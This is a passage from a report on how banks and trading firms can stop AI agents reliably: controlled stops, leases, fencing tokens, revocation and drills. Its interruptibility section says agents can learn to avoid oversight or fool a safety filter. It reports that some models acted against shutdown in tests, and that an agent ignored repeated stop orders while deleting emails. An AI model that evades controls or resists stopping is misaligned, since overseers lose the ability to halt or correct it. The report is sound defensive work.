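The bank should keep the approved version where the agent can't reach it. Perez points out that records an agent can modify or delete remain vulnerable even if someone later stops the agent. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and testing whether they can be restored.

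An old memory also lacks recent facts. If the agent raised a bakery's credit line on day 40 and the bank then restores the memory from day 0, the agent may treat the bakery's next request as its first. The agent should therefore read facts such as past increases from the ledger, and use its memory only for lessons about how to work. The bank can then discard the memory without losing facts about its customers.

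The reference copy is the quickest replacement for the live agent because it already runs on the same requests. But it will share any fault in the vendor's model or in a data feed that both versions use. For those faults, the bank needs a fallback that relies on neither, such as a simple fixed scoring rule or its own loan officers.

The fallback can provide less than normal service. Perez proposes legally requiring banks, hospitals and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service during an AI-related interruption, such as the ability to authorize payments. For the credit-line bank, that minimum might be letting customers draw on their existing credit while most requests for more wait.

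### How an abrupt stop does harm

Suppose a trading agent buys $10 million of bonds and is about to sell futures to hedge against a fall in the bonds' price. If the firm suspends the agent between the two trades, the firm holds the bonds unhedged and loses $100,000 if their price falls 1%.

In lending, the agent might send a payment through the gateway just before it loses access to the ledger. The customer then has the money, but the bank's records don't show the payment, so another program may send it again. Conversely, a shop owner might order stock after receiving a message promising more credit, then find that the payment to the supplier fails because the gateway never released the money.

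Stopping a system can also remove a safeguard that depends on it. Perez recounts how a freight train carrying crude oil stood overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. Its hand brakes weren't enough to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes that a running locomotive kept supplied with air. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. A bank could make a similar mistake by stopping a fraud agent that has to renew its hold on each suspicious payment every hour. The holds would expire and the payments would go out.

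Few laws take into account the disruption that a shutdown can cause. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 addresses the problem by defining three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

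For an agent, the equivalent of a category 0 stop is to revoke all its access at once. In a category 1 stop, the bank would refuse new requests, deal with unfinished actions and then revoke access. A category 2 stop would leave the agent connected but idle, which suits a ten-minute pause while someone examines an alarm.

The bank should normally use a controlled stop, because the agent grants no new credit while it winds down. The bank should set a deadline of, say, two minutes, after which software revokes the agent's access even if some work remains. A separate program should handle the unfinished actions, since the agent may mishandle them. An immediate stop is better if the agent could interfere with that program, or if the unfinished actions are causing the damage. The second condition applied to Knight Capital's router, which kept sending new child orders for parent orders it had already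 filled.

### A safe state for each system

The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act never defines that state. What counts as safe can depend on when the system stops. Perez explains that on modern trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

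For the credit-line agent, the bank could define a safe state for each system:

| System | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Credit ledger | Every customer has one confirmed limit, which matches the gateway, and staff can still make corrections |
| Payment gateway | Customers can draw credit that the bank has confirmed, repayments still come in, and unconfirmed increases are on hold |
| Customer messaging | The agent's unsent messages are on hold, while fraud warnings and notices from staff still go out |
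| Collections queue | Staff keep working on accounts they have verified, but don't chase customers whom the agent added after the suspected fault began |
| Loan-sale broker | The bank has no open offers from the agent, and its records show which loans the broker has already sold |

Each of these states leaves part of the system running. If the bank shut down the gateway, customers couldn't repay their loans, and if it shut down messaging, it couldn't tell them what had happened.

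### Unfinished actions

The agent issues an approval about every 30 seconds. If each one takes three minutes to pass through the systems, about six are unfinished at any moment. The bank can let each one finish, cancel it or try to reverse it.

Letting an action finish makes sense when leaving it half done would be worse. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing, as Perez recounts. Similarly, a bank may be right to honor its agent's approval if it has already made a promise to the customer. The suspension is only weak evidence that the approval was wrong. A bank that suspends its agent at a 10% chance of a fault will usually find that the agent was working properly, so it shouldn't reverse all the agent's decisions by default.

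Cancelling a request is simplest when no system has acted on it yet. If the ledger has received the request but not recorded it, the bank can withdraw it and return the customer to the queue.

Once some systems have acted, the bank can use a *saga*, a method database researchers introduced in the 1980s. A saga divides a long job into steps that take effect separately and pairs each with a compensating action. If the job can't continue, a program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

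| Step | Compensating action | When that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger records the higher limit | Record the old limit as a new entry | The customer now owes more than the old limit |
| Gateway makes $5,000 available | Withdraw whatever the customer hasn't drawn | The customer has drawn some or all of it |
| Messaging tells the customer | Send a correction | The customer has made plans that depend on the money |
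| Broker receives an offer of the loan | Withdraw the offer | The broker has sold the loan |

Suppose the bank stops the agent after the second step, when a customer who was already at the old limit has drawn $2,000 of the new credit. The program withdraws the remaining $3,000. It can then set the limit at the amount owed and lower it as the customer repays, since the customer now owes $2,000 more than the old limit. Compensation has to account for what people did in the meantime, whereas an ordinary database rollback removes changes before anyone else can see them.

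The order of the steps matters for the same reason. The bank should leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last, and send the message only after the gateway confirms that the money is available. If the process stops between those two steps, the recipient has money they haven't been told about, rather than a message promising money they can't use.

Sometimes the bank doesn't know whether a step happened. For example, the connection to the gateway may fail after the bank sends a payment instruction but before the gateway replies. Sending the instruction again could pay the customer twice. If each instruction carries a unique number, the gateway can detect a repeat and ignore it.

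When a payment can't be reversed, the bank should first record it in the ledger so that no other program sends it again. It can then ask the recipient to return the money, though the recipient may refuse or have spent it. If the payment was drawn on a credit line, it is a loan, so the bank can usually leave the debt in place on the agreed terms and block further drawing. A trading firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, but only at the current price, so the sale ends the exposure without recovering the loss.

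It is better to leave time to cancel the payment before it goes out. Perez suggests that the law require a delay between some instructions and their irreversible effects, such as a hold on a transfer before it settles. The credit-line agent grants $10,000 a minute at the approved rate, so with a ten-minute hold, a stop could always cancel the last $100,000. Perez would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. Blocking a stolen card, for instance, shouldn't wait ten minutes.

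### What an agent learns from being stopped

Suspensions can also change what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If suspensions lower its reward, it may learn to avoid situations where people suspend it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, even though the outdoor work is more important. A credit agent could similarly learn to avoid an industry where staff often pause it.

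Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. After each step, they move the old value part of the way towards a new estimate:

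Q-learning estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In an example adapted from theirs, an agent can handle simple requests for 0.9 points each or complex cases, which have two stages worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.5, an endless run of complex cases is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points, and an endless run of simple requests is worth 1.8, so the complex cases are the better choice.

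Now suppose staff interrupt half of the complex cases at the second stage, which then earns nothing. Before the agent adjusts to this, an uninterrupted second stage is worth 2 points, including everything that follows, and an interrupted one is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2, or 1. The two algorithms then value starting a complex case as follows:

| Second stage | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
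| Interrupted | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Average | 2 | 1.75 |

Sarsa's value for complex cases falls below 1.8, so it learns to stick to simple requests. Q-learning ignores the forced action and continues to prefer complex cases. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

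The conditions are demanding. The number of situations must be finite, and the agent must be able to get from any of them to any other. What happens next must depend only on the current situation and action. Rewards must stay within fixed bounds, updates must shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent must keep trying every action in every situation forever. To allow those trials, a stop order must sometimes fail to take effect, with a probability that falls to zero only over time. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers chose the right reward.

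A bank can't let an agent try every possible loan on every kind of customer, and it needs a kill switch that works the first time. The result still helps the bank avoid a specific mistake, which is treating an action that people forced on the agent as one the agent chose.

Lower limits and human approval can cause the same problem, since they also replace the agent's choice with another action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to such changes and found that agents trained with methods that only search for the policy with the highest total reward can learn to avoid the control. An agent might move towards situations with less oversight, or choose actions that don't set off the control, such as several small credit increases instead of a large one. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool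 the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. An agent trained with Q-learning has no such incentive, but for the same reason it doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself.

One agent can also learn from another's interruptions. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when the second car is too close. The second car therefore learns to follow closely, even though nobody has ever interrupted it. The front car's controls still work, but its passenger is now afraid to use them. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent wouldn't solve this.

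El Mhamdi and colleagues show that removing interrupted experience from the training data can solve the problem if the agents can detect interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories can itself introduce bias. In lending, for example, if staff mostly step in when the agent approves weak firms, deleting those cases would remove much of the evidence that such approvals go wrong. The bank should instead keep the cases, record who made each decision, and avoid counting the pause itself as a bad result. An agent that learns through memory needs the same care, because a note that staff paused a case after the agent asked for a tax return could lead it to stop asking for tax returns.

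Planned stops raise a different difficulty. Orseau and Armstrong note that if people interrupt an agent at a set time every night, they would want it to leave its work in good order first. But an agent can't prepare for a stop while learning to act as if there will never be one, and they leave this problem open. For a bank, the separate wind-down program mostly avoids the problem because the agent doesn't have to prepare.

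### Agents that depend on the one that failed

Suspending one agent may leave others working with missing or bad data. Narayanan and Nagaraj block every agent downstream of a failure. In their simulation of 17 agents, the agent that executes trades fails, and the six blocked agents include the one that monitors the firm's position limits and the one that warns staff when the firm breaches them. The firm would lose its limit monitoring just after its trading agent failed, perhaps with large positions open. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't discuss this consequence.

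If the trading agent has stopped reporting its trades, the monitor may miss a large breach. Exchanges and clearing firms also keep records of the firm's trades, so the firm could switch the monitor to those records and keep it running.

The simulation provides no evidence that blocking all six dependent agents was necessary. Narayanan and Nagaraj injected drift into the failed agent and exactly the six that depended on it, so they assumed that the fault had spread to every dependent. In practice, some dependents might detect and reject bad input, or use it only for unimportant work.

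Their rule also stops agents with more dependencies more often. In their simulated firm, the limit-breach warning depends directly or indirectly on three other agents. If each of those fails independently on 1% of days, the rule blocks the warning on about 3% of days, or seven trading days a year. The report formatter depends on six others and would be blocked on about 6% of days. Narayanan and Nagaraj also give each blocked agent a severity score, which starts from the agent's own risk score and adds points for each failed or blocked agent upstream. The failure adds 25 points to the report formatter's score and only 15 to the position monitor's, although losing the monitor would be far more dangerous. The monitor still has the higher total, 35 against 29.8, but only because its own risk score was higher.

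The 2010 halt to US deepwater drilling is a warning against suspending too broadly. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government ordered a six-month halt. As Perez recounts, a district court blocked the order, faulting the government for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

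A bank can decide in advance how each dependent agent should respond:

| Dependent agent | Response when its source fails |
|---|---|
| Takes actions that are hard to reverse, using the failed agent's output | Stop new actions that rely on that output |
| Can get the same information elsewhere | Switch to the other source and keep running |
| Monitors risk or warns staff, with no other source | Keep it running, label its results as unreliable and assign a person to check them |
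| Needs the output for only some of its work | Hold the affected cases and continue with the rest |

Blocking every dependent is still the right response if an intruder may have moved from one agent to another, because the other agents' own actions are then suspect. It is also reasonable for a few minutes if the bank doesn't know which agents used the bad output. The bank should exempt its monitors from that pause unless it suspects that the intruder controls them too.

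## Making the stop take effect in every system

Once the bank has chosen which agents to stop, it has to stop them in every system where they work. Closing an agent's main program often isn't enough, because work the agent started elsewhere may continue.

### What outlives the agent's program

If a manager closes the credit-line agent's program at two in the afternoon, all of these could still act at five past two:

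| What remains | Example | Why it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials | A key that opens the payment gateway until Friday | Any program with a copy can use it |
| Queued jobs | Six credit increases waiting for the gateway | The gateway collects them from the queue itself |
| Scheduled jobs | An evening update to the collections queue | A timer on another server starts it |
| Sub-agents | A helper that the agent started to write to customers | It is a separate program with its own credentials |
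| Retries | A payment instruction that failed the first time | Other software resends it until it gets a reply |
| Outside services | A loan offer that the broker has accepted | The broker's own software completes the sale |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's work continues after a controller has canceled the task and received confirmation, revoked the agent's credential, and seen its program exit. A queue had already accepted one of the agent's messages, and a program on another machine can still carry it out. The confirmation doesn't guarantee that the task has stopped, because MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request, which may arrive too late for the other side to act on.

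The software developers use to build agents has similar weaknesses. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six widely used open-source frameworks, using small programs that logged when each action took effect. Some actions took effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled, or after a timeout had supposedly ended it. Five of the frameworks can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step still went ahead. If the credit-line agent asked for approval to raise a limit and released the money in the same step, a reviewer who rejected the increase would be too late to stop the release.

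Khan then had live language models run tasks on unmodified frameworks, and an action got past the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural retail tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. A bank could easily miss it in ordinary testing.

### Why telling the agent to stop isn't enough

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that the agent compacted its context, lost the instruction to wait and began deleting. Willison (2026) reproduced her post with a description of the messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, but it kept running commands.

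Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. The agent stopped only when she ended every process there, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also records the case, but all the accounts rely on Yue's own.

It isn't clear why her messages had no effect. Ending the processes worked because everything ran on one machine, which would not be true of a bank's agent. Revoking the agent's access at the email provider should also have worked, wherever the agent was running.

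Mint's *Dodgy aides* reported in 2025 that some models have also acted against shutdown in tests. An agent may therefore miss a stop order, misunderstand it or work around it, and the bank may not know which has happened. Rather than rely on the agent to stop, the bank can enforce the stop in the systems that accept the agent's actions. If the ledger rejects the agent's commands, the agent can't change a credit limit there, whether or not it understood the order. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can still use its tools. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents in July through the systems receiving their actions.

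### How often harmful AI systems are stopped

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms, to find out what had stopped each system. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213 incidents. In 972, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Technical cutoffs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. The rest came from companies, platforms, government agencies and courts.

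Perez found that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop would have been possible but no one had the means or authority to carry it out. For agentic systems, technical capacity was missing instead, in 30 of 35 incidents. This gives only limited support for building better stops into agents at banks, because Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 incidents, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

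The coding is also uncertain. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, although this adjustment lowers scores sharply when most cases fall into one category. The models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, and the figures for agentic systems depend on the autonomy classification. Perez settled disagreements with rules fixed in advance and personally resolved those involving agentic systems. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed the coding of five.

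A bank shouldn't read the 80% as the failure rate of kill switches, because if a switch works before anyone suffers harm, the event will probably never reach the database. Perez also didn't count a company's withdrawal of a system after the harm was complete. The study is better evidence that many systems cause harm without anyone stopping them than of how well a stop works when someone uses it.

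### Four ways to cut off an agent

| Method | How it works | What can get past it | Cost to healthy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation sent to each system | Each system stops accepting the agent's credential | A lost message, a system missing from the list, or a separate credential the agent passed on | Almost none |
| Short lease | Permission expires unless a permission service renews it | Actions before the lease expires | The agent halts if renewal fails |
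| Central action gateway | Every action passes through one checkpoint, which can refuse it | Any route around the checkpoint | A delay on each action, and a complete halt if the checkpoint fails |
| Account-level block | A system refuses certain changes to an account, whoever requests them | Harm that doesn't touch that account | Staff and other agents can't make those changes either |

Revoking the agent's credential is the quickest method when everything works, but it requires the agent to have its own identity. If the agent logs in as a loan officer, revoking the credential locks out the loan officer too. OpenAI's security guidance for companies also recommends making agents identifiable and distinct from the users responsible for them.

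Khan built an action gateway called SoundGate to fix the faults in the six frameworks. It holds an action while a person decides, rejects actions from a cancelled run, and detects repeated actions. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. A single machine could handle around 12,000 actions a second, far more than a credit-line agent needs.

These results hold only if every action passes through the gateway. The bank can help ensure this by giving the gateway, rather than the agent, the real credentials for its five systems. Khan also used the operating system to block other network routes, but that doesn't stop a tool that acts through a shared file.

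An account-level block is useful when the bank doesn't know which program is at fault. For example, the bank could freeze the internal account that funds new credit increases. No agent could then release that money, even with a human employee's password. ESMA expects a similar separation in trading. A firm that gives clients direct market access must run its own checks on their orders instead of relying on the clients' checks, and only that firm may change the limits.

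The credit-line bank could sensibly start with revocation and short leases, since the lease limits the damage if the revocation gets lost. It could then add an account-level block as a backup that doesn't depend on the agent's credentials.

### When the revocation gets lost

Suppose the bank's permission service issues the agent a new 15-minute lease every five minutes. Each lease has an expiry time that the receiving systems check against their own clocks.

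1. At 1:58, the agent gets a lease that is valid until 2:13.
2. At 2:00, the manager orders a stop. The permission service refuses further renewals and sends a revocation to all five systems.
3. Four systems confirm within seconds. The message to the payment gateway gets lost because a network link has failed.
4. The gateway still has a working connection to the agent, so it continues to accept payment instructions.
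5. At 2:03, the agent asks for a new lease and the permission service refuses.
6. At 2:13, the old lease expires and the gateway rejects the next instruction, although the revocation never reached it.

At the approved rate, the gateway could accept instructions for up to $130,000 in those 13 minutes. If the agent had held an ordinary credential valid until Friday, the gateway would have kept accepting instructions until someone noticed the missing confirmation and found another way to cut the agent off. The bank should also allow for clock errors. If the gateway's clock is two minutes slow, the lease lasts until 2:15.

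The disadvantage of leases is that an outage of the permission service can stop an agent that is working properly. The agent has 10 to 15 minutes left on its lease when the service fails, so a half-hour outage leaves it idle for 15 to 20 minutes and delays 50 to 67 requests. A 60-minute lease renewed every five minutes would outlast the outage.

The bank can usually accept such delays for credit increases, but a fraud agent might need a longer lease, or a fallback that takes over when the lease expires. The program that handles unfinished actions needs its own permission, or it will lose access when the agent does.

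A lease protects the bank only if somebody can prevent its renewal. If the permission service renews every lease on request, the agent can keep working indefinitely. The stop order might also fail to reach the permission service, so the service could renew leases only while it receives a regular signal from the risk department's system that the agent is still approved.

### Numbered permissions

Even when a revocation arrives on time, old commands can still be waiting in a queue. A *fencing token* is a number attached to a permission that goes up each time the bank withdraws the permission and issues a new one. The receiving system uses this number to recognize and reject the old commands.

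If the credit-line agent works under permission 41, every command it issues carries that number, including any it gives to a queue, a timer or a sub-agent. At 1:59, it sends a payment instruction that gets stuck in a queue. At 2:00, the bank stops the agent and sets the payment gateway to accept nothing below 42. The queue delivers the instruction at 2:04, and the gateway rejects it because 41 is below the minimum.

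Numbered permissions also block old commands after a restart. If the bank switches the agent's old credential back on the next morning, any forgotten command from the day before becomes valid again. With numbered permissions, the restarted agent works under 42, while leftover commands still carry 41 and the gateway rejects them. Each command must keep its original number and not pick up the latest one when it runs. The gateway must also check the number and carry out the command in a single step, or the stop could come between the check and the payment.

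Zhu and Wang tested these parts separately. In each trial, a program scheduled an action before the stop and attempted it afterwards:

| What the stop did | Trials | What happened to the scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation and got a confirmation | 2 | The receiving system accepted it both times |
| Retired the old permission number at its source | 1 | The receiving system accepted it |
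| Retired the number and made the receiving system check it | 2 | The receiving system rejected it both times |

The full method also worked in one trial where the records had to be reloaded after a restart, and in another where a program started with an out-of-date copy of them. These tests used local stand-ins and no outside services, so they don't show how a commercial payment system would behave. But the scheduled action was the same each time, so it is fairly clear that the check at the receiving system caused the difference in results.

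Fencing tokens don't help when a message is lost. In the earlier example, the payment gateway would never have received the new minimum and would have kept accepting permission 41 until the lease expired. The bank therefore needs fencing tokens to block old commands and leases to limit how long a system can act on outdated information.

The bank also needs to know whether the stop has worked. Zhu and Wang's method returns one of three results: no authority from the stopped permission remains, some remains, or the evidence is insufficient. The bank's control screen should show the same three results. At 2:05 in the earlier example, it should list the payment gateway as unknown. It should never show a system as stopped just because that system failed to reply before a timeout.

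Checking each system separately can also miss messages in transit. The ledger may have nothing left to send, and the payment gateway nothing left to process, while a message is still traveling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent with a record of what happened to it.

### Authority passed to other agents

An agent may pass some of its authority to sub-agents, each of which may get its own credential. The bank should record who authorized each credential so that it can withdraw every credential that came from the stopped agent.

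Stopping an agent is harder if several agents share a helper. Suppose one helper writes to customers for both the credit-line agent and a fraud agent. If the bank revokes all the helper's access, fraud warnings stop, but if it leaves that access in place, the helper may send the credit-line agent's remaining promises of new credit.

*VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking authority among agents at different organizations, would have the bank withdraw only the authority that the credit-line agent gave the helper. The helper could keep working because the fraud agent had also authorized it, but a helper with no other valid authorization would have to stop, even at another company. Zhu and Wang add that a task both agents have authorized may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to the fraud agent's permission. Without this safeguard, work that the credit-line agent started could continue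 just because the helper still has authority from the fraud agent.

### How long a stop can take

For each system, the bank can add the longest time it might go on accepting the agent's commands to the time it needs to finish those it has already accepted. The slowest system determines the result:

worst-case stopping time = largest value of (permission delay + queue-clearing time)

With leases, the permission delay can last the full lease, because the agent may have renewed just before the stop. The table uses invented queue-clearing times for the credit-line agent and assumes every revocation gets lost.

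| System | Minutes to clear its queue | Total with a 15-minute lease | Total with a 60-minute lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ledger | 1 | 16 | 61 |
| Payment gateway | 5 | 20 | 65 |
| Customer messaging | 3 | 18 | 63 |
| Collections queue | 10 | 25 | 70 |
| Loan-sale broker | 30 | 45 | 90 |

The worst case is therefore 45 minutes with the shorter lease and 90 minutes with the longer one. Shortening the lease everywhere except at the broker would leave both figures unchanged. But if the bank kept 15-minute leases elsewhere and gave the agent only one minute at a time to make offers to the broker, the worst case would fall from 45 minutes to 31.

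The bank can calculate how much money is at risk from the permission delay alone, because clearing the queue completes old commands without accepting new ones. Under the earlier limit of $250,000 on bad credit, the bank had 50 minutes to stop its faulty agent. A 15-minute lease leaves 35 of those minutes to notice the fault and order a stop. With a 60-minute lease, the agent could grant $300,000 of bad credit even if the bank ordered the stop at the first faulty decision.

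A revocation that reaches the system will normally cut the delay to seconds. The bank should still plan for the longer delay that applies when a revocation doesn't arrive if exceeding its loss limit even once would be serious.

### Backups that fail together

If a stop works 99% of the time in each of five systems, and failures in one system have nothing to do with failures in another, the chance that all five stops work is:

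0.99⁵ = 95.1%

So about one stop in 20 would leave at least one system accepting the agent's commands. The bank can improve this by adding a second, independent way to stop the agent in each system. If the second path works 95% of the time, both paths fail in 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, of cases. Each system then stops the agent 99.95% of the time, and the chance that all five do is:

0.9995⁵ = 99.75%

The stop would then be incomplete only about once in 400 times, even though the second path is less reliable than the first.

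However, the two paths may not be independent. Many companies use a single identity service to check who is logging in and what they may do. Suppose outages of this service cause all of the first path's failures, and staff must log in through it to use the second path. The second path is then useless whenever the first fails, so all five stops work 99% of the time and fail together the other 1%.

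An identity outage leaves all five systems running, while the original failures nearly always left only one. The 99% is higher than the original 95.1% only because failures that used to happen separately now happen together. With two independent paths in each system, the chance of all five failing at once would have been less than one in a trillion.

An average failure rate may also understate the chance of failure in an emergency. An intruder who has taken over an agent may attack the identity service too, so that it fails just when the bank needs it.

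The second path should therefore work without the identity service. A lease can do this if each system checks the expiry time itself, because an outage of the identity service then prevents renewal and the lease still expires. But an intruder who controls the service could keep renewing the lease. The bank might therefore keep a separate emergency login in the payment gateway that lets two named employees freeze the account that funds new credit. Perez would go further and legally require a working means of stopping an agentic system at each place where someone can halt it.

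Before relying on figures like 99.75%, the bank should list what each path depends on, including its network, power supply, software vendor and staff. It also needs drills to find out whether the 99% and 95% are realistic.

### Singapore's proposal for checking each action

On 3 July 2026, MAS, together with financial institutions and technology firms, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for checking agents' actions. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. No action may go ahead until the agent has declared it and the system has authorized and assessed it. Fintech News Singapore adds that the framework covers when to call for human review and how to record decisions. SAFR's intended uses include payments, trading orders and credit approvals.

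In the credit-line bank, the agent might request a $5,000 increase in a bakery's credit limit. The checkpoint would confirm that the agent may make such changes, compare the request with the bank's limits, and then allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. To stop the agent, the bank could make the checkpoint refuse every request.

The approach makes sense for agents that act "at a speed beyond practical human intervention" (Rajah & Tann Asia, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*). It also requires a bank to decide in advance what its agent may do. But SAFR's checkpoint is a form of action gateway, so the agent can bypass it if it has another route to the ledger. A check before execution also doesn't by itself stop an action that passed at 1:59 and is still waiting in a queue at 2:00. The bank would need to check the action again just before it executes,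 ideally with a fencing token.

An approved action can also change before it is executed. IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, gives the example of someone approving a payment of 50.00 that a system then executes as 5,000.00. Earlier checks can all pass because the agent's credential and authority may both be valid. The payment gateway should therefore compare the exact amount and recipient with what the checkpoint approved.

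According to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement. This suggests the design is practical but doesn't show how many bad actions the checks catch or how quickly they can stop an agent. SAFR is also voluntary, and Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain.

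### Agents that another company runs

A bank or trading firm might use an agent run by an outside provider. ESMA's briefing says that a firm using an outsourced trading algorithm should be able to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the provider's consent or intervention. A provider's contractual promise to stop the algorithm on request would therefore not be enough, because the firm would still depend on the provider to act.

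This standard is stricter than the one ESMA applies elsewhere in the briefing, where it accepts that a firm may lack direct control over an outside system and may have to meet some technical requirements through a contract with the provider. The firm remains responsible either way. A lender would do well to adopt the stricter standard, since a provider's service desk may be slow or closed, or may disagree that anything is wrong.

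The firm can meet the standard without controlling the provider's computers if it controls the connection to the market. For example, it can require all orders to pass through its own order gateway and shut it when necessary. If the provider sends orders straight to an exchange, the firm needs a way to make the exchange or its broker block them. In lending, the bank should issue the credentials for its ledger and payment gateway itself and never let the provider create new ones.

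The provider's agent might keep running and still hold customers' data after the bank cuts it off, but it couldn't lend any more of the bank's money. The bank would also have to stop the provider from acting in the bank's name elsewhere, such as by making offers to the loan-sale broker.

A person who has presented an agent as authorized can remain legally bound by what the agent does after its authority ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that this common law rule protects someone who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation. If a bank revokes its agent's authority at 2:00 and a broker without notice of the revocation accepts an offer from the agent at 2:05, the bank may have to honor the sale.

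Blycha and colleagues propose a shared legal and technical system in which withdrawing an agent's authority would also invalidate every credential based on that authority, including those of its sub-agents. Other companies' systems would then refuse the agent once the revocation reached them or the credential expired. The design still lacks testing in practice, and it can't bind companies that don't take part.

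The bank can get some of the same protection from an ordinary contract with the broker. The contract could require the broker to check that each offer carries a current permission. It could also name an address for stop notices that works at any hour and state who bears the loss on loans sold before a notice takes effect.

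## Testing the stop and deciding when to restart

A plan for stopping an agent relies on guesses, such as how soon a system will reject old commands or whether the officer on duty will answer the phone. Drills replace some of these guesses with measurements. They also give staff practice at restarting the agent, which usually takes much longer than stopping it.

### Four kinds of drill

| Drill | What the bank does | How often | What it leaves out |
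|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Software withdraws a test credential in one system, then tries a harmless command with it | Every hour | Staff, and systems working together |
| Full stop in a test copy | Staff stop a complete copy of the agent while it handles simulated requests | Every month | Real customers and the broker's real system |
| Limited live stop | Staff stop the real agent for a small share of customers | Every quarter | A stop at full volume |
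| Fault drill | Staff break something on purpose, then repeat the full stop | Every quarter | Faults nobody thought of |

The yearly stress test under the European Commission's RTS 6 must also cover the kill function, without affecting live trading. The firm therefore needs a test copy of its trading system in which it can stop everything under heavy load.

A live stop can reveal differences between the test copy and the real systems. Suppose the credit-line bank assigns 5% of its customers to a separate instance of the agent with its own credentials. That instance handles ten requests an hour, so stopping it for half an hour delays about five. But it makes only six approvals an hour, each taking three minutes, so it will usually have no unfinished actions when staff stop it. Staff should submit a few requests of their own just beforehand so that some actions are in progress. Once these small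 drills go well, the bank could pause the whole agent for ten minutes each quarter, which would cost $8,000 a year at the earlier estimate of $2,000 a pause.

For the fault drills, the bank could start with these four:

| Fault | How staff create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable system | Block the link between the permission service and the payment gateway | The control screen lists the gateway as unknown, and the gateway refuses the agent once its lease expires |
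| Expired administrator account | Let one emergency login lapse | A second employee's login works, and an alert has already warned about the first |
| Full queue | Put 10,000 harmless commands in the queue | The stop message doesn't wait behind them, and the receiving system rejects them as they arrive |
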